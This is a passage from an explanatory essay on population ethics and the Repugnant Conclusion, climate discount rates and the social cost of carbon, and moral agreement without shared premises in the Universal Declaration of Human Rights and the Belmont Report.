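- that a population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off
- that it can be bad to add a group of people, but better to add a larger group who are worse off than they are
- that no number of excellent lives could make up for lowering one person from just above zero to just below it

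Economists are still looking for the least bad way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proposes one that keeps axioms that are standard in population economics. If its ranking is complete and transitive, it must have at least one of the other four consequences.

In *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, Arrhenius points out that all the earlier results include a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who accepts that conclusion, as Huemer does, can therefore keep the other conditions. But the total view has consequences that are even harder to accept. Adding a million people in torment, each at −100, to Z would lower Z's total from 300 million to 200 million, still twice A's total.

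### A joint statement

In a short statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers agree on three points. A theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. Other properties of a theory also matter and may be decisive.

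They do not say the conclusion is true, and their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition against it, for reasons like Huemer's. Others think that "a life worth living" is too unclear a notion to assess the conclusion, or that even the average view has repugnant implications when a policy adds people without affecting those who already exist. They also report that Parfit changed his mind about his method. In 2017 he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because people cannot reject strong arguments just by claiming that their conclusions are implausible.

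Some readers objected that philosophers should publish arguments rather than collect signatures. They also pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, so an equally distinguished group might have signed the opposite statement. That is quite possible, since *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, a book chapter from the same year, reports that most philosophers seem to agree with Parfit that the conclusion is unacceptable.

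The signatories' statement is good evidence that "an acceptable theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion" fails Sidgwick's agreement condition, because a claim fails that condition if even a few people who are as likely as anyone to be right reject it. The statement is weak evidence of what most experts think, since the signatories were not a random sample.

### What other people think

Philosophers often appeal to people's intuitions about populations, but until recently hardly anyone had surveyed those intuitions. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 people.

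In one of them, participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good" and 7 "much better", the average rating was 5.06 if the added person was extremely happy and 3.08 if they were extremely unhappy. So most people do not seem to share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people.

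In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with larger but less happy populations. They leaned towards 100,000 people at 90, but preferred the 1,000 to 100,000 people at 50, and even to a billion at 50. A life at 50 is far better than one barely worth living, so they seem to reject even a much weaker claim than the Repugnant Conclusion. But making the larger population 10,000 times bigger hardly changed their ratings, as one would expect if Huemer is right that people can't grasp large numbers. Participants told to think hard before answering gave more weight to total happiness than those told to follow their gut, though on average they still preferred the smaller population.

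The participants cared about averages even when this had strange results. In a further experiment, they judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. No theory in the table fits all these answers. The experiments on happy newcomers also did not test dominance addition itself, because their newcomers were much happier than everyone else, while those in A+ are much less happy.

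Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, studied a related idea called the Asymmetry, which holds that a child's prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create it, but the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create it. Philosophers have often said that common sense supports this. Spears described a couple with two children who were deciding whether to have a third, and asked Americans online which of several facts should count morally. Nearly three-quarters said that both a very good life and a very bad one would count. Only about 15 per cent gave answers that fit the Asymmetry.

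People were more likely to support the Asymmetry if they read about the good life before the bad one. This effect appeared mainly among those who did badly on three arithmetic trick questions that psychologists use to measure how much people reflect before answering. Spears suggests that reflective answers deserve more trust than quick ones on such an unfamiliar subject. That is plausible, but people who are good at arithmetic may also just be more comfortable adding up lives.

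The philosopher Jonas Aaron argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022) that confounding factors make the study invalid. A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about experiments by Caviola and colleagues, had a similar worry about those experiments. In his experience, it is very hard to get people to consider only a new life's value to the person living it, and not its effects on parents and society. Spears answers in *Reply to Aaron* (2022) that no questionnaire is perfect, but that an intuition that takes so much philosophical care to isolate may not be common.

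The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the paper by Caviola and colleagues. David Reinstein, who summarised their reports, considers the paper a strong start that needs follow-up. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, questioned some further experiments, in which participants said what percentage of people in a world would have to be happy for it to be good overall. Even when happiness and suffering were equally intense, the average answer was about 62 per cent. Caviola and colleagues took this to show that people give suffering more weight than happiness. Bruers replied that people might answer just as cautiously if asked what percentage would have to be unhappy for the world to be bad overall, which would mean they weigh the two equally.

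The second evaluator, who was anonymous, doubted that the answers were moral intuitions. When two populations had the same total happiness, fewer than half the participants realised it. The evaluator also objected to reporting an average of conflicting opinions as what "people believe". In the experiment on intensity, for instance, the most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would say.

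### How doubt accumulates

A person who is unsure of the premises can still check whether her degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences, are consistent. As with the neighbour's doubts about the hen argument, her doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. If she is 90 per cent sure that Z is not better than A, she must think that at least one of the three premises has a 30 per cent or greater chance of being false.

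A very small survey illustrates the check. In *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Grilo (2022) asked readers of an online forum how likely each statement was to be true. Fourteen people rated the premises, but only six rated the conclusion, because he added that question later.

| Statement | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance addition | 14 | 85.5% | 71.6% |
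| Non-anti-egalitarianism | 14 | 90% | 76.6% |
| Transitivity | 14 | 98% | 87% |
| Repugnant Conclusion | 6 | 27.5% | 37.5% |

It would be incoherent to hold all four median views, though there may be nobody who does, since the medians come from different groups. Doubts of 14.5, 10 and 2 per cent about the premises add up to 26.5 per cent, so a person with those doubts would have to give the conclusion at least 73.5 per cent. For each of the six people who answered about the conclusion, Grilo multiplied their credences in the three premises. The median product was 27.5 per cent, the same as the median credence in the conclusion, so those six seem to have been roughly consistent. One forum member commented that he did not know what "dominance addition" meant.

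Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct only if the premises are statistically independent, so that learning whether some are true would not change our credence in the others. Doubt can then build up quickly in a long argument. If ten independent premises are each 95 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It is 50 per cent if no two premises are false together, because the ten doubts of 5 per cent then add up. It is 95 per cent if the premises are either all true or all false. Doubts about moral premises probably overlap a good deal. Someone who doubts that different people's well-being can be added up, for instance, has a reason to doubt several premises of population ethics at once. The chance that the conclusion is true can also be higher than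 the chance that all the premises are, since it might be true for some other reason.

Arrhenius's impossibility theorem implies that if there is a complete and transitive ranking, at least one of his four conditions is false. If someone is certain that there is such a ranking, the probabilities she gives to each condition being false must therefore add up to at least 100 per cent. She cannot coherently be more than 75 per cent sure of every one of them, however obvious each looks.

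### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, quote John Broome's complaint that uncertainty about population prevents people from working out what to do, although "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out". One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. For each option, a person multiplies its value under each moral theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then chooses the option with the highest sum.

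Suppose she gives the average view 90 per cent credence and the total view 10 per cent. To combine them she needs a common scale, and one way to get it is to multiply every average by a million, so that one extra unit for one person in A counts equally on both views. A then beats Z by 97 million on the average view, and Z beats A by 200 million on the total view. Weighted by her credences, that is 87.3 million in favour of A and 20 million for Z, so she should choose A.

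Now let Z contain a billion people at 3. The average view still favours A by 97 million, because the average in Z has not changed. But the total view now favours Z by 2,900 million, and a tenth of that, 290 million, outweighs the average view. Even if she gave the total view only 1 per cent, Z would rank higher once it contained more than about 3.2 billion people.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this happens quite generally. As the number of lives grows, a person who follows this method will increasingly choose what the total view or a critical-level view recommends, even if she gives those theories little credence. Which of them prevails depends on her credences. Suppose she gives 10 per cent credence to the total view and 20 per cent to a critical-level view with the level set at 5. Each extra person at level 3 then adds 0.3 on the first theory and subtracts 0.4 on the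 second, so enlarging Z lowers its expected value. The total view prevails over the average view in large populations, but not necessarily over a theory whose stakes grow as fast.

One objection to the scale is that nothing in either theory requires multiplying the averages by a million, and Eckersley says that a fixed exchange rate between totals and averages makes no conceptual sense. If she multiplied the averages by a billion instead, Z would still win at the original credences, but it would need about 291 billion people. She could prevent this result by rescaling the theories for each choice so that they always have equal amounts at stake, but then the exchange rate between them would vary from one decision to the next for no moral reason.

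Many people also find it fanatical to follow a theory because it assigns the highest stakes, even when they think it almost certainly false. The obvious alternative is to follow the theory one finds most likely, but the decision then depends on how one counts theories. Someone who gives the average view 60 per cent and the total view 40 per cent would follow the average view. If she then split the average view into two versions and gave each 30 per cent, the total view would become the most likely theory, and she would follow that instead. And someone who is certain that Z is worse than A, however large Z is, can treat Greaves and Ord's result as a reason to reject the method.

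Eckersley, a computer scientist, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should be able to treat some outcomes as incomparable, or assign probabilities to rival rankings, and should ask for human supervision when no option is clearly better. He thinks designers should not settle the matter by picking a theory, or give such systems an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty.

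Zuber and colleagues mention the more reassuring possibility that theories which disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion may agree about every choice anyone will actually face. A population has to be enormous before lives barely worth living outweigh ten billion excellent ones, and there may never be room for that many people. The farmer cannot count on such agreement, though, because either of her possible flocks would fit in her barn. If her ten comfortable hens would each have a welfare of 100 and the thousand others a welfare of 3, the total is 1,000 for the small flock and 3,000 for the large one.

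## The discount rate in climate policy: how far a verdict moves with its moral premises

Climate policy is a good case for studying how far people with different moral premises can agree about what to do, because climate economists express some of those premises as numbers. They can change one number slightly, keep the rest the same and see how much the verdict changes, which they call sensitivity analysis. A verdict is robust if it holds under every premise in the disputed range.

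Much of the argument concerns the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in money, of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If it is $185, a measure is worth taking only if it prevents emissions for less than $185 a tonne. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US government had used estimates of this cost to assess more than 60 major regulations, including standards for appliances, vehicles and power plants.

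To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists forecast population, income and emissions, use a climate model to work out what an extra tonne changes, and put a price on the results, such as lost crops and early deaths. Much of the damage will come decades from now, so they have to decide how much it counts today. They do this with a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse. At 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage in 100 years counts as about $14 today. At 7 per cent, it counts as about 12 cents.

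### The Ramsey formula

Many economists and governments base the discount rate on a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, in 1928:

discount rate = δ + *ηg*

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which welfare counts for less with each year that passes before someone enjoys it.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. If η is 0, it is worth the same to everyone.
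- *g* is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.

Growth is a forecast that people will be able to check in a hundred years. The other two terms, δ and η, are largely moral premises. A positive δ makes people count for less because they live later. A positive η makes a dollar count for less when it goes to someone richer, so economists often treat η as a measure of aversion to inequality.

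The two terms are separate reasons for discounting. If consumption grows by 1.3 per cent a year, people will consume about 3.6 times as much in a century as they do now. An extra dollar would do them about 27 per cent as much good as it does people today if η is 1, and about 8 per cent as much if η is 2. These reductions apply even if everyone's welfare counts equally. A positive δ reduces the dollar's value further, however rich or poor the later people are.

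Ramsey thought δ should be zero and called any other value "ethically indefensible". Sidgwick's axiom of prudence is a similar claim about a single life.

η is hard to settle by asking people how much more a dollar matters to the poor. The Finnish survey produced ratios of two and seventy, depending on the question. For the two incomes in that survey, those ratios correspond to an η of about 0.5 and about 3, respectively.

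### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the UK government that called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought policy should start gently and tighten over time. Most of their disagreement came from the discount rate.

Stern used a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 1. With growth of 1.3 per cent, this gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and $100 of damage in 100 years counts as about $25 today. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2. With the same growth, his rate is 4.1 per cent and the damage counts as about $1.80. (In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues put Nordhaus's long-run rate at 4.5 per cent. The lower figure here comes from combining his moral premises with Stern's growth rate.)

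When Nordhaus put Stern's values into his own climate model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold. He then kept Stern's low δ but raised η until the model's interest rates matched those in real markets again, and the recommended price fell back to roughly where it had started. A near-zero δ therefore doesn't lead to drastic policy by itself. In the Ramsey formula, a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of about 3.1 give the same discount rate as Nordhaus's own values, 4.1 per cent.

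Stern defended a low δ by arguing that people's interests should not count for less because of when they are born. He set it at 0.1 per cent, rather than zero, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change, leaving nobody for climate change to harm. As Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) note in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, this amounts to a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at one in six, which would make δ about 0.18 per cent. The size of Stern's δ therefore depends on a factual premise about extinction, combined with the moral premise that δ would otherwise be zero.

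The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a δ of zero would require people alive now to give up too much. If there are endless generations to come, even a tiny benefit to each could justify an enormous sacrifice today. John Broome suggested that a low discount rate could be morally right and still do harm in practice, because present voters make the decisions and may refuse to pay. Someone could accept this point about political support without changing δ.

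### Reading the rate off the market

Nordhaus thought that the discount rate should match the returns people can earn on investments. Suppose the farmer can build an earth bank for $5 that will prevent $100 of flood damage to her land in 100 years. If she invested the $5 at 4.1 per cent a year instead, it would grow to about $278 by then. Whoever lived on the land could repair the damage and have about $178 left, so building the bank looks like a poor way to help them.

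This argument is strong if somebody actually invests the money and passes it on. If the farmer spends the $5 on herself, her successors get the flood and no fund. The market return is then only what she could have earned for them, and it doesn't compensate them for the damage.

Nordhaus also objected to having one planner's ethics decide for the whole world, and suggested that Stern was perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Market rates at least reflect the choices of millions of people, but those choices are mostly about their own savings, and people who will be born in 2100 have no part in them. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite several authors who argue that using a market rate is itself a moral choice.

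It is also unclear which market rate to use. Drupp and colleagues report that between 1900 and 2016 government bonds worldwide returned an average of about 1.8 per cent a year after inflation, and short-term government bills about 0.8 per cent. From 2000 on, bonds returned 4.8 per cent and bills −0.5 per cent. $100 of damage a century from now counts as 92 cents today at the first of these recent rates and $165 at the second.

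Even a single agreed market rate would not determine the moral premises δ and η, because many pairs of values fit it. The choice of pair matters whenever growth changes or the damage falls on people of different incomes.

### Changing one premise at a time

The farmer's bank is worth $5 if the damage it prevents counts as more than $5 today. With growth at 1.3 per cent, Stern's and Nordhaus's values can be combined in four ways:

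| δ | η | Discount rate | What $100 of damage in 100 years counts as | Build the $5 bank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $24.90 | Yes |
| 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $6.30 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $7.00 | Yes |
| 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $1.80 | No |

Changing either δ or η alone from Stern's value to Nordhaus's makes the damage count for about a quarter as much. Nordhaus's η therefore matters nearly as much as his δ, although his critics often focus on δ.

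The table also shows why testing whether a verdict is robust requires changing premises in combination as well as one at a time. Someone who started with Stern's values, tried a higher δ, put it back and then tried a higher η would get the same verdict each time and might think it was robust. But the verdict no longer holds when both δ and η are raised together.

Finding the point where the verdict changes is more informative. The $5 bank is worth building at any discount rate below about 3.04 per cent. With Stern's δ, the rate stays below that threshold if η is less than about 2.3. With Nordhaus's δ, η must be less than about 1.2. Two people who disagree about η can then see whether their disagreement affects the verdict. If both accept Stern's δ, but one thinks η is 1.3 and the other thinks it is 2, they can still agree to build the bank.

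Some verdicts hold in all four rows. A bank costing $1 is worth building in every case, and one costing $30 in none.

The growth forecast can also reverse the verdict. On Nordhaus's moral premises, the $5 bank is worth building if growth is below about 0.8 per cent. Rennert and colleagues' median projection for average growth up to 2300 is 0.88 per cent, with a range from 0.17 to 2.7 per cent. The threshold falls within that range, so a person could be certain of Nordhaus's moral premises and still not know whether to build the bank.

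If growth stops, η makes no difference, and the damage counts as about $90 with Stern's values and $23 with Nordhaus's. If people get poorer by 1 per cent a year, the figures are $247 and $165. The later victims would then be worse off than the farmer, so aversion to inequality becomes a reason to do more for them. Nordhaus's higher η, which makes him discount heavily when growth is positive, now increases the weight he gives to the damage.

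### Estimates of the social cost of carbon

Real climate models add up damage over centuries, but the discount rate still has a large effect. Rennert and colleagues ran one model with four different rates, each of which applies to the near future and then varies with growth. They ran it 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty about the climate, the economy and the damage:

| Discount rate | Average cost per tonne | Range covering 90% of runs |
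|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12–$197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23–$280 |
| 2% | $185 | $44–$413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94–$626 |

Judged by the averages, a measure that prevents a tonne of emissions for $60 passes at all four discount rates, and one that costs $350 fails at all four. A measure that costs $100 passes at 2.5 per cent but fails at 3. The ranges show that factual uncertainty is also large. At 2 per cent, the highest figure is more than nine times the lowest.

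Both δ and η change between these runs, so the runs do not isolate a moral premise. In the 3 per cent run, δ is 0.8 per cent and η is 1.57, while in the 2 per cent run they are 0.2 per cent and 1.24. Rennert and colleagues chose the values to fit the behaviour of interest rates and growth, rather than on moral grounds. Testing what follows from rejecting pure time preference would require different runs, with η held fixed.

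Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, compared 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. Discounting accounted for the largest share of the variation they could explain, at 25 per cent, followed by differences between models at 24 per cent. Assumptions about whether climate change does lasting harm to the economy accounted for 13 per cent. Estimates that used a discount rate below 2.5 per cent averaged $231, against $107 for the rest, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

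So the discount rate matters more than any other single premise, but other factors account for three-quarters of the explained variation. Settling the moral dispute about future people would still leave a wide range of estimates.

Although the discount rate is disputed, many studies do not show how their results depend on it. Zito Guerriero and colleagues checked 515 studies that had produced new estimates. About 60 per cent of those from the 2000s reported results for more than one discount rate, compared with only about half in recent years. Readers of the other half cannot tell whether a small change in δ would alter the verdict.

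### Rich and poor people alive at the same time

The usual reason for a positive η is that a dollar matters less to the rich. That reason should apply between rich and poor people alive today as well as between people in different centuries. But most studies use average consumption at each date, so they treat a dollar lost in a poor country like a dollar lost in a rich one. In effect, they use a positive η across time and an η of zero across borders.

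Economists can correct for this with equity weights, which count losses to poorer people more heavily. If η is 1, a $10 loss to someone who lives on $100 counts as much as a $1,000 loss to someone who lives on $10,000.

This can change the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus a great deal. Suppose the flood will hit a distant village where people now consume a tenth as much as the farmer, and that their consumption will grow at the same 1.3 per cent as hers. Their losses count 10 times as much as hers would if η is 1, and 100 times as much if η is 2. The $100 of damage therefore counts as about $249 with Stern's values and $180 with Nordhaus's. Stern's figure is now about 1.4 times Nordhaus's, down from almost 14 times. Because the villagers will consume less even after a century of growth than the farmer does today, both figures are above $100 and a higher η makes the damage count for more.

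Equity weights can raise estimates of the social cost of carbon by a factor of up to eight, according to research that Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite. Yet the share of studies using these weights fell from almost 40 per cent in 2000–2005 to less than 5 per cent in 2020–2025.

A common defence of leaving them out is that a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Amartya Sen replied that this test is either redundant or unacceptable. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the test isn't needed. If they don't, it is unclear why the losers should be content that they could have been paid.

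Another possible defence is that η represents several things at once, and people may want a different value for each. Someone could care a lot about inequality between generations and less about inequality between countries. Economists have developed formulas that allow this, but anyone who uses them needs to explain why the two kinds of inequality should be weighted differently. Using a single average for the whole world only avoids the question.

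Pricing deaths raises a similar problem, because economists often base the price on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and richer people can pay more. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bressler in which this method makes one death in Ireland count as much as 76 in Niger. Giving every life the same value raised Bressler's estimate of the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380. Anyone who accepts something like the equality axiom for people has a reason to prefer the $380 estimate, whether or not they extend the axiom to hens.

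### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting what rate they would recommend for projects whose effects last more than a century, and also asked for their values of δ, η and *g*. They received 197 usable responses, 185 of them with numbers. A later survey put the same questions to philosophers. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues compare the two groups:

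| | Economists: median | Economists: lowest to highest | Philosophers: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% | 0% to 10% | 2.4% |
| δ | 0.5% | 0% to 8% | 0% |
| η | 1 | 0 to 5 | 1.3 |
| Growth | 1.6% | −2% to 5% | 1.5% |

Both groups gave an average discount rate of about 2.3 per cent. More than three-quarters of the economists said they would be comfortable recommending 2 per cent, and 68 per cent recommended a rate between 1 and 3 per cent. That is a good deal of agreement compared with Martin Weitzman's earlier survey of economists, in which answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent. But rates between 1 and 3 per cent can still lead to very different policies, because $100 of damage in a century counts as $37 today at 1 per cent and as $5.20 at 3 per cent.

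The evidence about philosophers is much thinner. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91 per cent of philosophers were comfortable with a 2 per cent discount rate, but that is ten of the 11 who recommended a rate. Nesje and colleagues found 46 philosophers with relevant expertise, and 29 took part. Many of the others may have declined to recommend a rate because they think a single number is the wrong way to approach the question.

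Their comments suggest this too. One philosopher wanted a δ of 0 for wrongful harm to later people, such as climate damage, and 3 per cent for everything else. Another would accept discounting benefits to people better off than we are, but not to people worse off. A third defended a positive δ that falls almost to zero over a few generations, on the Confucian ground that people are allowed to care more about those closest to them. Several wanted to replace the calculation with rules about rights or sustainability, or to leave the rate to democratic debate. Economists more often kept the framework and proposed technical improvements.

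Only about a fifth of each group recommended exactly the rate that the Ramsey formula gives for their own values of δ, η and *g*. When Drupp and colleagues applied the formula to each economist's values, the median result was 3 per cent, one percentage point above the median recommendation.

One good reason to depart from the formula is that nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. People who are unsure of their future income have a reason to save more, and the same reasoning supports a lower discount rate. If growth varies randomly from year to year, an extended formula subtracts ½*η*(*η* + 1)σ², where σ² is the variance of growth. With an η of 2 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 0.75 points. Economists whose comments mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower on average. Those who mentioned the growing scarcity of natural goods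 recommended rates about a point lower.

Still, 2 per cent looks more like a considered judgement than a result derived from moral premises. Some experts may have started from a rate that seemed reasonable without checking that their values of δ and η implied it. A follower of Rawls would accept that if the experts then tried to remove any mismatch. But it makes agreement on 2 per cent weak evidence of agreement on the moral premises behind it.

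### When agreement depends on growth

Nesje and colleagues also ran an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model with each group's median moral values, δ and η, taken from the people who had given both. The medians were 0.5 per cent and 1 for the economists, and 0.075 per cent and 1.25 for the philosophers. In both cases the recommended policy kept warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century, with a social cost of carbon slightly above $200.

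People can reach the same verdict from different premises in other fields too, such as human rights, but here one can calculate why they agree. With growth of 1.6 per cent, both pairs of values give a discount rate of about 2.1 per cent. The philosophers discount less for time and more for wealth, and these differences cancel out.

They cancel out only because growth is close to that figure. If growth stopped, $100 of damage in a century would count as $93 for the philosophers and $61 for the economists. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, the figures would be $326 and $165. One philosopher in the survey thought that climate change might make growth negative, in which case the two groups could disagree about policy when the damage was worst.

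### Choosing the range

Governments have to pick a number in the meantime. In 2020 the UK government used a δ of 0.5 per cent, which, according to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), came from the median answer in a survey of experts. In the US, the federal government's most commonly cited social cost of carbon in 2022 was $51 a tonne, calculated at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The first Trump administration had also used 7 per cent, which makes the social cost of carbon about a seventh of what it is at 3 per cent. New York State raised its figure from $40 to $125 by using 2 per cent instead of 3.

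A median gives an official a figure she can defend, but it doesn't show whether the verdict would change under a different choice. She could instead sort proposals into those that pass at every rate in the disputed range, those that fail at every rate, and those that depend on the rate. Only for the last group does she have to take a side on δ and η. On Rennert and colleagues' averages, that group includes measures costing between $80 and $308 a tonne. If she also thinks equity weights may be justified, the upper limit could be several times higher.

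For some risks, even this may not be possible. Weitzman showed that if people are averse to risk and extreme climate catastrophes are not rare enough, the expected damage from another tonne of emissions can be infinite. His result is a reason for precaution, but it does not determine how much to spend.

She also has to decide which views belong in the range, much as Sidgwick had to decide whose disagreement counted. The farmer's $5 bank is worth building at every rate from 1 to 3 per cent, which covers most of the economists' recommendations. But one economist recommended 10 per cent, and at that rate the farmer shouldn't spend even a cent to prevent $100 of flood damage a hundred years from now.

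## Agreement on verdicts without shared premises: human rights and research ethics

The economists and philosophers who converged on a discount rate could calculate why their different moral premises led to nearly the same policy. People who agree on a moral verdict for different reasons usually can't, and they often prefer not to discuss those reasons. Two well-known examples of such agreement are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the rules on experiments with human subjects that a US commission proposed in the 1970s.

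### A survey about human rights

In 1946 the United Nations set up a Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, to write an international bill of rights. UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, set out to find the philosophical principles behind such a bill. In the spring of 1947 it sent a questionnaire to between 150 and 170 people and institutions, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). About 60 replied, including Gandhi and the composer Arnold Schoenberg.

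The replies did not point to a single foundation. Lo Chung-Shu wrote about a Confucian approach to human rights, and S. V. Puntambekar about a Hindu one. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought critics had destroyed the theory of natural rights on which earlier declarations relied. The British art historian Herbert Read considered it futile to discuss human rights until people had done something about sadism and aggression.

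A committee reviewed the replies and sent a report to Roosevelt's commission. The commission, most of whose members had apparently never heard of the survey, voted 8 to 4 against distributing the report to member states.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain offered an explanation of how people with such different views could agree. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* quotes his story of a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had drafted a list of rights together. The drafters answered that they agreed on the rights "provided we are not asked why".

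Maritain thought it mattered which justification of human rights was correct. In a speech to UNESCO, which appears in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*, he said that his own was the only one with a solid basis in truth, and he expected a Christian and a rationalist to go on fighting about theirs. But he thought they could still draw up common principles of action. He called this "the last refuge of intellectual agreement among men" and thought it was enough to undertake a great work.

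### How wide the agreement was

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Six of the abstaining countries were communist. The others were Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, whose government was introducing apartheid.

The delegates deliberately left the foundations of human rights open. Brazil wanted Article 1 to say that God created human beings in his own image. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, preferred a text that people of any belief could accept. In the final version, human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience", with no mention of who or what endowed them.

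The UN had only 58 members at the time, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. In the 1990s, when critics complained that human rights were a Western idea, some scholars cited the UNESCO survey as proof that every culture already accepted the principles behind them. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, describes hearing this argument at a conference in 2005. He later searched the archives and found 22 replies that UNESCO had left out of its 1949 book about the survey. He also found refusals to take part, including one from Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over.

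Goodale concludes that the survey is not plausible evidence of universal agreement. That seems right, since sixty prominent people cannot speak for every culture, and several of them disliked the idea. Maritain's story is not evidence about the UN delegates either, since he was not directly involved in making the declaration, according to the historian Samuel Moyn in *On the champions of human rights*. The vote is better evidence of wide agreement, but only among governments.

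### Eleven commissioners

In 1974, after the press reported serious abuses, the US Congress created a National Commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects. In the most notorious case, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had observed about 400 black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them, to see how the disease developed. According to *Public Moral Discourse*, institutional review boards were central to the commission's advice. These committees check whether proposed studies protect their subjects.

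Five of the commission's eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with them, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that they nearly always came close to agreement, even on details such as the consent procedures for research with five-year-olds, despite a joke that they would decide "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five. This held as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones.

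They disagreed about which principles justified their recommendations. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. In Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He noticed that they were surer of their verdicts than of their principles, much as people were sure that two and two make four before anyone derived it from axioms. He came to suspect that principles do little to support a moral verdict, and mainly connect it with a person's religion or philosophy.

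Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, who had been one of the commissioners, turned this experience into a theory in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry is an old method of resolving moral problems by reasoning from cases. Jonsen and Toulmin thought that people understand morality mainly through clear examples, such as those of cruelty or fairness, which even a small child can recognise. A casuist judges a difficult case by working out which clear case it most resembles.

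### Three principles from the same commission

The commissioners did agree on some principles, however. Congress had asked them to identify the basic ones, and they set out three in the Belmont Report, which they finished in 1978:

- Respect for persons: let people make their own decisions, and protect those who are less able to. In practice, this means that researchers must get informed consent.
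- Beneficence: avoid harming people, and make the benefits as large and the risks as small as possible.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, for example by not experimenting on poor patients just because they are easy to recruit.

Tom Beauchamp, who drafted much of the report as a commission staff member, later disputed Toulmin's account. He wrote that the transcripts show the commissioners moving constantly from principles to cases and back again, which sounds more like reflective equilibrium than casuistry.

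Toulmin could reply that the commissioners had made many of their recommendations before they finished the Belmont Report, and that a Catholic and a humanist can accept its principles for different reasons. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens his claim, because it means that the commissioners disagreed only about their deepest reasons.

The principles also leave a lot open. The commissioners noted in the report that respect for persons seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer for research and protecting them from pressure to volunteer. Someone who knew only the principle could not tell which should take priority.

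Toulmin blamed appeals to principle for the deadlock over abortion, where one side insisted on an unqualified right to life and the other on an unqualified right to choose. He thought discussion would be more productive if people weighed the conflicting considerations at each stage of pregnancy. But principles may not have caused the deadlock. If one person thinks abortion is like killing a child and another thinks it is like refusing to donate a kidney, they already disagree about which clear case to start from.

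### Rawls and Sunstein on agreement

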